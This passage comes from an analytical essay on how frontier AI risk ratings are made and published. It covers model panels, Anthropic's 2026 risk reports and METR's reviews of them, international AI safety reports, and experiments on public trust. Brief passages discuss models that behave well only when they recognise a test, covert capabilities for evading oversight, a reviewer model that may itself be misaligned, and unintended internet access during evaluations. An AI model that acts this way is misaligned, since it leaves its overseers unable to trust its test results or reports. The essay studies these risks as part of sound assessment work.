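where r is the reliability of one run. Five runs give 0.85, which matches Kauk's result, and 17 would give 0.95. Organisers can thus reduce random variation cheaply, but averaging does nothing about errors that recur in every run.

Prompts are easy to save, but a small change in wording can have a large effect, as it did with the ransom question. Search results are harder to control. In his October 2026 column, Harford reported that AIRO's forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was less than 5%, down from 6% at launch. The fall could reflect news, different search results, random variation or a change in the models. To find out, the institute could rerun September's models on the pages they read in September, if it kept copies of those pages and the models are still available.

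Developers eventually retire or update their models, and outsiders cannot keep a copy of a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Organisers who need the panel's result to stay repeatable can use a model that anyone can download and keep an archived copy. Lorenz and Fritz found that two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, were about as accurate as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 on their benchmark questions. Organisers could use one of these for the permanent record and a stronger model for comparison.

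Even so, an archived model only lets researchers repeat the same panel's answer. Running the protocol on a model from another developer is the equivalent of recruiting new experts, and doing so changed the estimate of the number of ransomware attackers from 27 to 175.

### Judging evidence, and judging one's own developer

A model panel must also judge how good the evidence is, and tests of this skill give mixed results. Lacombe and colleagues also gave their guessing test on IPCC confidence levels to models from 2025 and earlier. The best model without web search was right 48.7% of the time. With search it reached 89.3%, but the IPCC's reports are online with the levels printed after the statements, so the model may have looked them up. One model wrote a short program that guessed from key words, such as "high" for a sentence containing "very likely", and the program was right 40.7% of the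 time. Some of the models' success may therefore come from the wording rather than from understanding the evidence.

The models mostly overestimated confidence, and one did so more the longer it reasoned, at least up to a point. By contrast, Kauk found that newer models' estimates of existential risk hardly changed with more reasoning, although the upper ends of their ranges rose. Organisers should therefore test how reasoning time affects the answers to their own questions.

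Judging research proposals is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better proposal in 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance. Better general ability evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement of safety research. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

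There is also a conflict of interest. All four models on AIRO at launch came from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose products could contribute to the catastrophes in question. A developer could train a model, deliberately or not, to play down such risks or to repeat the company's own warnings. The large gap between the estimates from Anthropic's two models suggests there is no single company line, but it doesn't rule out bias. Organisers could test for bias by asking models from several developers about each developer's products, then swapping the company names in the evidence. If a model's estimate falls whenever its own developer's name appears, organisers should exclude that model from that question.

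### Where a model panel is useful

Organisers can use a model panel to find faults in a question before people spend weeks on it. If the personas' estimates split between $165,000 and $550,000, for example, someone should reread the briefing. Organisers can also rerun the panel, leaving out a different row of the evidence table each time, to see which findings humans should check most closely.

Between meetings, a model panel could help the person who watches for review triggers. Suppose a new test result raises the simulated estimate for the hospital attack from 4% to 9% on models from three developers. That would be a good reason to reconvene the human panel, but not to change its grade. If the organisers publish the simulated figures, they should put them in a separate row, with each model's name, version and date, and never count the personas as additional experts.

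## What published frontier AI risk reports show of their procedure

Developers and international bodies publish assessments of frontier AI, mostly without the formal elicitation a panel would use. Readers can still ask the same questions about them: how the grades are defined, where the evidence came from, who judged it, how several opinions were combined, and whether others could repeat the work. The AI developer Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than it has to, so its reports are a good place to start.

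### Anthropic's ratings

Under its own safety policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that each report should set out threats, evidence and analysis, and that the company only promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking full external review. The second report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. Its 186 pages cover the models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a more capable model for internal use, called Model 2.

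Three of its ratings compare with those of February as follows:

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Automated AI research | Low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low | Low but not negligible |

The weapons rating rose because filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months on conversations between the models and about 50,000 contractors. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes the check that followed. A Claude model searched about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic still raised the rating because one unnoticed fault made it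 more likely that there were others. Outsiders can follow these counts, but without the conversations they can't check how many exchanges the model missed.

Anthropic's rating for automated research stayed the same while the evidence behind it got weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* (2026), a regional news story, Anthropic also consulted 31 specialists about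 research in fields such as chips, robotics and biotechnology.

The two editions are harder to compare because Anthropic changed two of its capability thresholds between them, those for automated research and new kinds of weapons. The new weapons threshold covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes. The IPCC had the same difficulty when it redefined its colours. A developer can avoid this problem by also grading the new models once under the old definitions.

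### From eight claims to one rating

The misalignment rating is the easiest to trace because Anthropic sets out its argument in numbered claims. Apart from honest mistakes, Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's principles for the model.

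Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. It divides misalignment into three types. Some is already known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations, and some may be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each type,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm not prevented,

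and the total is the sum of the three results. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post, matches the claims to the parts of this formula:

| Type | Probability | Harm if it exists | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (claim 2) | Likely (claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat likely (claim 6) |
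| Unknown, in particular contexts | Combined with harm: low (claim 4) | Combined with probability | Likely (claim 5) |

The other claims support the whole structure. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately evade oversight. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment that someone introduces deliberately is low.

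Claim 3 rests on four arguments. Experience with earlier Claude models and tests of the current models each suggest that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with adversarial training processes and a review of how Anthropic trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". From these, Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely".

That step is sound only if the four arguments are at least partly independent. Suppose each argument alone would move someone from even odds to a probability of 20% for "unlikely" or 35% for "somewhat unlikely". If the arguments are fully independent, the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25, or about 0.018, which is a probability of 1.8%. If all four rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at about 20%. The right figure is probably in between, because one problem could weaken several arguments. For example, if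 models behave well only when they recognise a test, Anthropic could be wrong about both earlier and current models. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, and Mowshowitz thinks it undermines the tests more than the company allows.

The headings of the claims use the words without numbers, so the 20% and 35% are invented. The definitions Mowshowitz discusses cover kinds of misalignment, not probability terms. Readers can't find a definition elsewhere either, since neither the IPCC's scale nor that of US intelligence agencies includes "somewhat unlikely".

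Claims about prevention have the same problem. If "likely to be mitigated" means an 80% chance, prevention cuts the expected harm to a fifth. On a scale where each grade spans a factor of ten, that would move some "low" risks to "very low", but not all of them.

Anthropic concludes from its claims that the risk is very low, then rates it as low "in an abundance of caution" because its uncertainty has grown. This is defensible if the rating measures expected harm, because a greater chance that Anthropic's argument is wrong should then raise the rating. For example, if the expected harm is 1 unit when the argument is right and 100 units when it is wrong, a 5% chance of being wrong raises the expected harm to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 units, almost six times as much. But a general allowance for caution that isn't based on an estimate mixes confidence into the grade, so readers would have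 learned more from "very low, with less confidence than in February".

Some readers took the new rating to mean that the danger itself had changed. Axios' headline was that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising", and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm. The article also quotes the details that the rating was "genuinely contested" within Anthropic and that the arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low. Admitting this dissent is useful, and a count of how many people preferred each rating would make the admission more useful.

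Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating but not all the reasoning. He points out that claim 8 already puts one part of the risk at "low", so the total could hardly be "very low". He rejects claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and has probably not prevented the harm. He also doubts the company would notice trouble quickly. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records.

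The claims also depend on each other, like the factors in SaferAI's risk models. Anthropic acknowledges that if claim 1 is false, many of the others fail too.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet this standard, since a critic can identify exactly where the argument fails. But to show that a risk is not "low", a critic also needs to know the upper limit of "low".

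### Who checked Anthropic's work

Before publication, Anthropic asked a copy of Claude Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section. According to Clubic, the model could read many internal messages, confidential documents and the company's code, and it finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section an honest and broadly faithful account of what Anthropic believes, and found nothing it thought the authors knew to be false. One of its three criticisms was that a passage was too reassuring, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment research.

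Mythos 5's extensive access as a reviewer let it find things an outsider would have missed, but it was also one of the models under assessment. If it had been misaligned in the way the section describes as unlikely, its favourable review would have provided no evidence.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can request an external review but had not done so when the report came out. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed two sections. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments. Mowshowitz's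 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) states in a heading that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so it had much of the same evidence as Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the two disagree about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to prompt action. METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

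These reviews are the closest thing to a second panel for a developer's report, but they test reproducibility only weakly because METR knew Anthropic's rating before giving its own. The IPCC's reviewers likewise knew the ratings they were reviewing. A stronger test would give METR the evidence and definitions without the rating.

A reviewer can agree with a grade and still find the published argument for it inadequate. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. Most readers have only the public version, but for that review METR had also seen five passages missing from it and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

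Redactions can limit the reviewers' own reports too. In November METR published a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some internal disagreements. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up.

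For its review of the risk report, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. That right is a good minimum for any assessment with secret evidence.

### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI grades what a model can do instead of how much harm it is likely to cause. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and defines them for each type of risk. For example, a model reaches "High" in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The 2021 baseline is the same for every model. An internal group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

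Outsiders can test such thresholds more easily than a rating of "low" risk, but learn less from them about the likely harm. OpenAI also handles uncertainty differently, and can act on it without changing a grade. According to Axios, it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

Dissent at OpenAI has sometimes become public only when people leave. David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports for major launches, announced his resignation in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026). He wrote that AI companies are not nearly careful enough. A section for minority views in a safety report would give the people who write it another way to raise such concerns publicly.

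### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* synthesises existing research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the text under the chair, Yoshua Bengio, and outside specialists review early drafts. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then comments on the full draft, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", and the chair has ultimate responsibility.

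This clearly shows who took part and in what order, but not how the writers settle a disagreement, such as one between a company and an academic reviewer. The disclaimer says the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other contributor, so readers can't assume that a particular expert endorses a particular sentence.

The summary mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words. It separates harms that are already happening from others that are "more uncertain but could be severe". It describes a slowdown in progress, continued growth at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible until 2030. This is an honest description of a wide range of views, but almost any outcome would fit it, so nobody could later score it as a forecast. Bengio writes in the foreword that this edition also draws on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute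 to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts, which are easier to check.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from around the world, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

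The panel must document both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The summary relies on words such as "may" and "likely". For instance, the panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which a reader could take to mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

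A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They object that the report smooths over disagreements that a panel of 40 experts from different fields must have had. They would like to see the competing positions, the evidence for each and how strong that evidence is. They also ask the panel to publish its method, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views.

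Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's choice of evidence and topics. The panel warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but its claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues see no explanation of how the panel corrects for this. They also cannot tell why the panel gives frontier AI and catastrophic risks more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. The emphasis could reflect a considered judgement or simply the interests of prominent members.

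Tucker and colleagues are also concerned about conflicts of interest. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of members' interests. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations, while the IPCC's declarations are confidential and go to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues favour public, itemised declarations and a committee that can exclude members from particular decisions. They stress that they have no evidence of improper influence. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

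The panel could have described in a page or two how its members reached agreement. Its best defence is that it calls the report preliminary in the introduction and promises to update and revise it. A first report can reasonably leave some scientific questions for later, but this description would have helped readers most while the evidence was still incomplete. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) likewise argues that the panel's scientific credibility depends on its method.

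Agreement between the two international reports is not independent confirmation. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the *International AI Safety Report*. Both reports also describe the same "evidence dilemma" for policymakers.

### The reports side by side

| Question | Anthropic | Bengio and colleagues | UN panel |
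|---|---|---|---|
| How do they express risk? | Ratings such as "low", based on claims such as "somewhat unlikely" | Mostly prose, with some forecasts from other organisations | Prose, with words such as "may" and "likely" |
| Can readers trace the evidence? | The argument, yes; much of the data is internal | Yes, to cited research | Yes, to cited research, some of it from developers |
| Who judged? | The company, with later reviews by METR | More than 30 writers, with named reviewers | 40 named members |
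| How did they reach one answer? | Numbered claims, then a higher rating for uncertainty | The writers decide which comments to use, under the chair | "Broad consensus"; critics want a published method |
| Is dissent visible? | Partly: the misalignment rating was "contested" | A general disclaimer | A general disclaimer |
| Could an outsider repeat it? | Only with internal access | The stages, but not each judgement | The reading, but not how members agreed |

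Anthropic's report shows most clearly how its conclusions follow from its claims, but it discloses the least of the underlying evidence. The international reports disclose more of their evidence and explain less of how they reach their conclusions. Neither kind gives outsiders every assessor's separate answer and the rule for combining them, as the hospital panel's record would.

### What the rules require

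Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

In the EU, developers of the most capable models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They can express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and in numbers or words. For each model, they also send regulators a report that documents the analysis and explains why they consider the risk acceptable. The code calls for model evaluations to be reproducible, but does not ask the same of the judgement used to turn test results into a risk estimate.

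California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later recover that part of the record, but only what the developer wrote down.

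New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. The state has since amended the law to follow California's more closely. Even the original provision did not cover the opinions of the people who interpreted the tests.

Developers can also keep their legal documents separate from their fuller voluntary ones. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls the framework weaker than the safety policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. The August report therefore contains a detailed argument because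 of a policy that the company can change. The rules in the EU, California and New York don't require developers to publish how they combined their assessors' opinions, or to find out whether other assessors would reach the same grade.

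## Whether showing the procedure makes a summary more credible

One argument for publishing more of the procedure than the rules require is that readers would find the grade more credible. But "credible" can mean either that a summary deserves belief, because the assessors used good evidence and sound methods, or that people believe it. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) treats trustworthiness as a property of the communicator and trust as something the audience does. People can trust a company or panel more or less than it deserves.

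Some proposals assume that a process that is credible to scientists will also be credible to policymakers. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise expert consensus. It predicts but does not show that a process that convinces AI scientists will probably convince policymakers too.

The hospital panel is open about its uncertainty when it gives a range of 2–10%, and about its procedure when it publishes its protocol, its experts' answers and its rule for combining them. Most experiments on trust have tested openness about uncertainty, so they give only indirect evidence of how openness about procedure affects trust.

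### How a visible procedure could help

Outsiders can find errors in a published record, as a critic did after reading the wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's question about rapid AI progress. Most readers will never open the record, but they benefit if someone else checks it.

Publishing a protocol in advance stops the authors from choosing a rule after seeing the answers. If the grade changes in the next edition, readers can check whether the question, the definitions or the panel changed too.

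A published record may be evidence that a panel was careful even before anyone checks it. Suppose a reader thinks that 60% of panels are careful, and that 90% of careful panels publish a full record but only 30% of careless ones do. A reader who sees a full record should then put the chance that the panel was careful at 82% (0.54/(0.54 + 0.12)). If careless panels learn to publish equally impressive records just as often, the chance stays at 60%, and the record is useful only if someone examines it.

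### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC's report on climate impacts said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was very high if the world kept warming at the same rate. The report cited the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on an interview with one glaciologist. Reviewers of the draft questioned the passage, but the authors kept the date. Critics later followed the citations back to the magazine, and in January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for the mistake.

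The IPCC had already published rules for checking sources from outside scientific journals, but its authors did not follow them, so the rules did not prevent the error. The published citations helped outsiders find it almost three years later.

In 2010 the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The IPCC's three working groups described uncertainty differently. According to *Uncertainty*, the reviewers recommended that all three adopt the method of the group on reducing emissions, which rated the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts. They also wanted authors to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and to record how they had reached each rating. They warned that authors could express high confidence in a statement so vague that nobody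 could refute it.

The IPCC followed much of this advice in its next two assessments, but authors can still give a likelihood, because ratings of evidence and agreement don't indicate how probable an outcome is. The IPCC also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Under the 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, the glacier passage should have carried a rating of limited evidence, but its writers would have known that only if they had looked up what WWF's report was based on.

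It is unclear whether the reforms led people to trust the IPCC more. Comparing surveys from before and after 2010 could not easily isolate the reforms' effect, because hackers had released climate researchers' private emails in November 2009, causing a separate scandal. Zommers and colleagues did not measure trust in the burning embers.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Experts often worry that people will think less of them for admitting uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the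 figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The researchers report the effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. These are the combined results of the four experiments, compared with a figure on its own:

| Added to the figure | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (no clear effect) |
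| Statement in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

To see how large these effects are, suppose we pick one person at random from the group that saw only the figure and one from the group that also saw a range. If the answers follow bell curves, the first person will trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. If the second person came from the group that saw the statement in words instead of the range, the first would trust the number more 65% of the time.

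Another experiment is useful for AI panels because it used a very wide range. People read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Adding the range did not significantly reduce their trust in the number. Trust did fall when the researchers left out the 116,000 and gave only the range. A panel should therefore give its median next to its range, as in "4.5%, with a range of 2–10%".

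The researchers also tested a real news story on the BBC's website with 1,531 readers. Some saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The second group thought the figure was slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the first group did. The readers had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians, whom they rated 5.28 out of 7 on average.

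Later research mostly agrees. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people, which found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 studies and finds no overall effect on trust in the source. Most of these studies used invented communicators. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), almost all measured trust immediately after people had read the text, so they cannot show how people react to years of uncertain reports.

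People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research on environmental health risks, in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers may react worse to disagreement among experts than to other uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which reviewed 43 articles, found that admitting gaps in knowledge made information seem more credible (d = 0.09), but that reporting a lack of consensus had a negative effect (d = −0.12). Both effects are tiny, so a panel has little to lose by publishing its members' separate answers. Labels for the quality of evidence may matter more. Kerr, Schneider and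 colleagues cite research in which people trusted claims less when told that the evidence behind them was low-quality.

Such a loss of trust can be appropriate. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had not realised a number was uncertain have good reason to trust it less once they know. A panel with only weak evidence should want readers to be cautious.

Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust if the conclusions later change. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people an invented statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation. When new findings overturned the statement, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for a government representative who had to lower an estimate of how well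 vaccines worked. Grades for frontier AI may change within months, so for an AI panel this benefit could be larger than any effect on the day of publication.

### Balanced and persuasive texts

An organisation that wants governments to act on AI risk may be tempted to leave out evidence that weakens its case. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the effect of including such evidence in two UK experiments. They took official texts written to persuade and rewrote them to cover both risks and benefits, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct common misunderstandings.

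The first experiment compared a balanced and a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines among 1,959 unvaccinated adults. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the information was 5.39 for the balanced text and 5.28 for the persuasive one, which is not a significant difference. In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power station. They trusted the balanced text a little more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70, d = 0.17) and also trusted its authors a little more (4.63 against 4.35, d = 0.20).

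In both experiments, the balanced text did best among people who started out sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people's reactions to uncertainty depend on whether the evidence fits their beliefs. A balanced summary might therefore help most with readers who doubt that frontier AI is dangerous. However, both persuasive texts argued for a technology, and a text that warns against one could have a different effect.

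People trusted the persuasive text on nuclear power less, but it produced more support for the power station. An organisation that judges its summaries by how many readers they persuade may therefore conclude that balance doesn't work.

### Does explaining a decision raise trust?

Experiments on government decisions come closer to testing openness about procedure. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019), in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, questioned 1,546 Dutch adults about the national regulators for finance, education and health care. A control group read only a general description of a regulator. The other groups also read that it had given an organisation a second chance after a violation and later sanctioned it. Some of these groups read nothing more, while others also read how the regulator had decided on the sanction (through hearings,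 for example), why (to protect vulnerable pupils or clients), or both.

People who read about the decisions trusted the education and health regulators more than the control group did. For the finance regulator, the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the kind of information people received explained only about 2% of the variation in trust.

This is weak support for publishing a procedure. The control group read about no decision, so the others may have gained trust from seeing a regulator do its job. A better test compares people who learned only the decision with people who also learned how the regulator made it, and those groups trusted the regulators about equally. Giving reasons had an additional benefit only for the education regulator.

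Other studies also suggest that reasons matter more than a full view of the process. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept a decision-making process if they learned the reasons for the decision, even if officials had met behind closed doors and explained themselves afterwards. Full openness did better only when the debate was respectful and rational. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues describe a later experiment on school rules in which reasons raised acceptance but an account of the deliberations did not. They also cite an experiment in which information about the procedure raised trust in local government, so the evidence is mixed.

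The effect of showing the procedure may also depend on the subject. De Fine Licht (2014) argues in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* that openness does less for a decision's legitimacy when lives are at stake, as they are in an assessment of catastrophic risk. Accepting a decision is also different from believing a risk estimate, since someone can accept that a regulator acted fairly and still think it got the facts wrong.

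An AI panel will probably gain more public trust from a page of clear reasons than from a transcript of its discussion, but the full record is still worth publishing for the people who will check it.

### What nobody has tested

No experiment has tested whether showing the procedure behind a frontier AI risk summary makes people trust it more. The individual experiments above questioned members of the public, and most were about present facts or government decisions. Kause and colleagues' survey of IPCC experts measured how the experts understood confidence terms, not whether they trusted the reports. Policymakers could react differently from the public, since they have staff who can read a long record and may have political reasons to welcome or reject a grade.

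Researchers could test this by giving officials a sound AI risk summary or one with a serious flaw, such as an incident that the assessors counted three times. Half of the officials would also receive the record of the procedure. The results might look like this invented example, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Trust in the sound summary | Trust in the flawed summary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the record | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
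| With the record | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.45 |

Officials who see the record are much better at telling the two summaries apart, which is the main reason to publish it. But average trust falls, so an experiment that measured only average trust would make the record look like a failure.

### What openness can cost

*Understanding Transparency Failures* (Villeneuve, Heide and Mugellini, 2025) cites research in which government transparency had drawbacks or harmful effects. An AI panel faces several such risks.

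An expert who works for an AI developer or a ministry may hesitate to give a high estimate that their employer will see. Suppose the three hospital experts who privately believed 8%, 10% and 20% all wrote 5% instead. The panel's median would still be 4.5%, so the grade would not change, but its highest answer would be 6% and readers would think the experts largely agreed. Replacing names with codes reduces this hesitation, provided organisers promise the codes before the first round and an independent moderator, not the employer or the sponsor, keeps the list of names.

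A long protocol can create false precision by making ten guesses look like a measurement. *Uncertainty* similarly argues that the IPCC's formal language makes the knowledge it covers appear complete and pushes aside research that is hard to rate, such as small local studies. In 2007 the IPCC left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its assessment of sea-level rise, although it disclosed the omission. Someone who planned sea defences from the main figures could have built them too low. An AI panel's statement of confidence helps to prevent such misreadings, but the panel should also list, as prominently as the number, any dangers it could not estimate.

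An organisation can disclose selectively by publishing a complete record of one panel and withholding others. Resampling the hospital panel's answers gave a grade of "high" in 44% of draws. A sponsor who wanted that grade and ran three similar panels would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.56³) of getting it at least once. The published record would be accurate, and an outsider who recomputed the grade would find nothing wrong. To prevent this, the sponsor can register every panel publicly before it meets, and the moderator can confirm that all of them reported.

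**Conflicts of interest.** Readers may reasonably distrust a developer's assessment of its own models, however well it documents the procedure, because the developer still employs the assessors. Having outsiders do the assessment may not fully solve the problem. Bommasani acknowledges that even the academic conference he recommends depends heavily on AI industry money. An independent moderator can choose the experts and run the discussion, but the moderator also has to be paid, which could create another conflict of interest.

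A panel that can't avoid conflicts of interest can at least publish the grade with and without the answers of the members who have them, so readers can see how much those answers affect the result. Suppose the hospital expert who answered 1% and one of the two who answered 2% worked for AI developers. Without them, the median would rise from 4.5% to 5.5% and the grade from "moderate" to "high", so readers would know that the published grade depends on those two people's answers.
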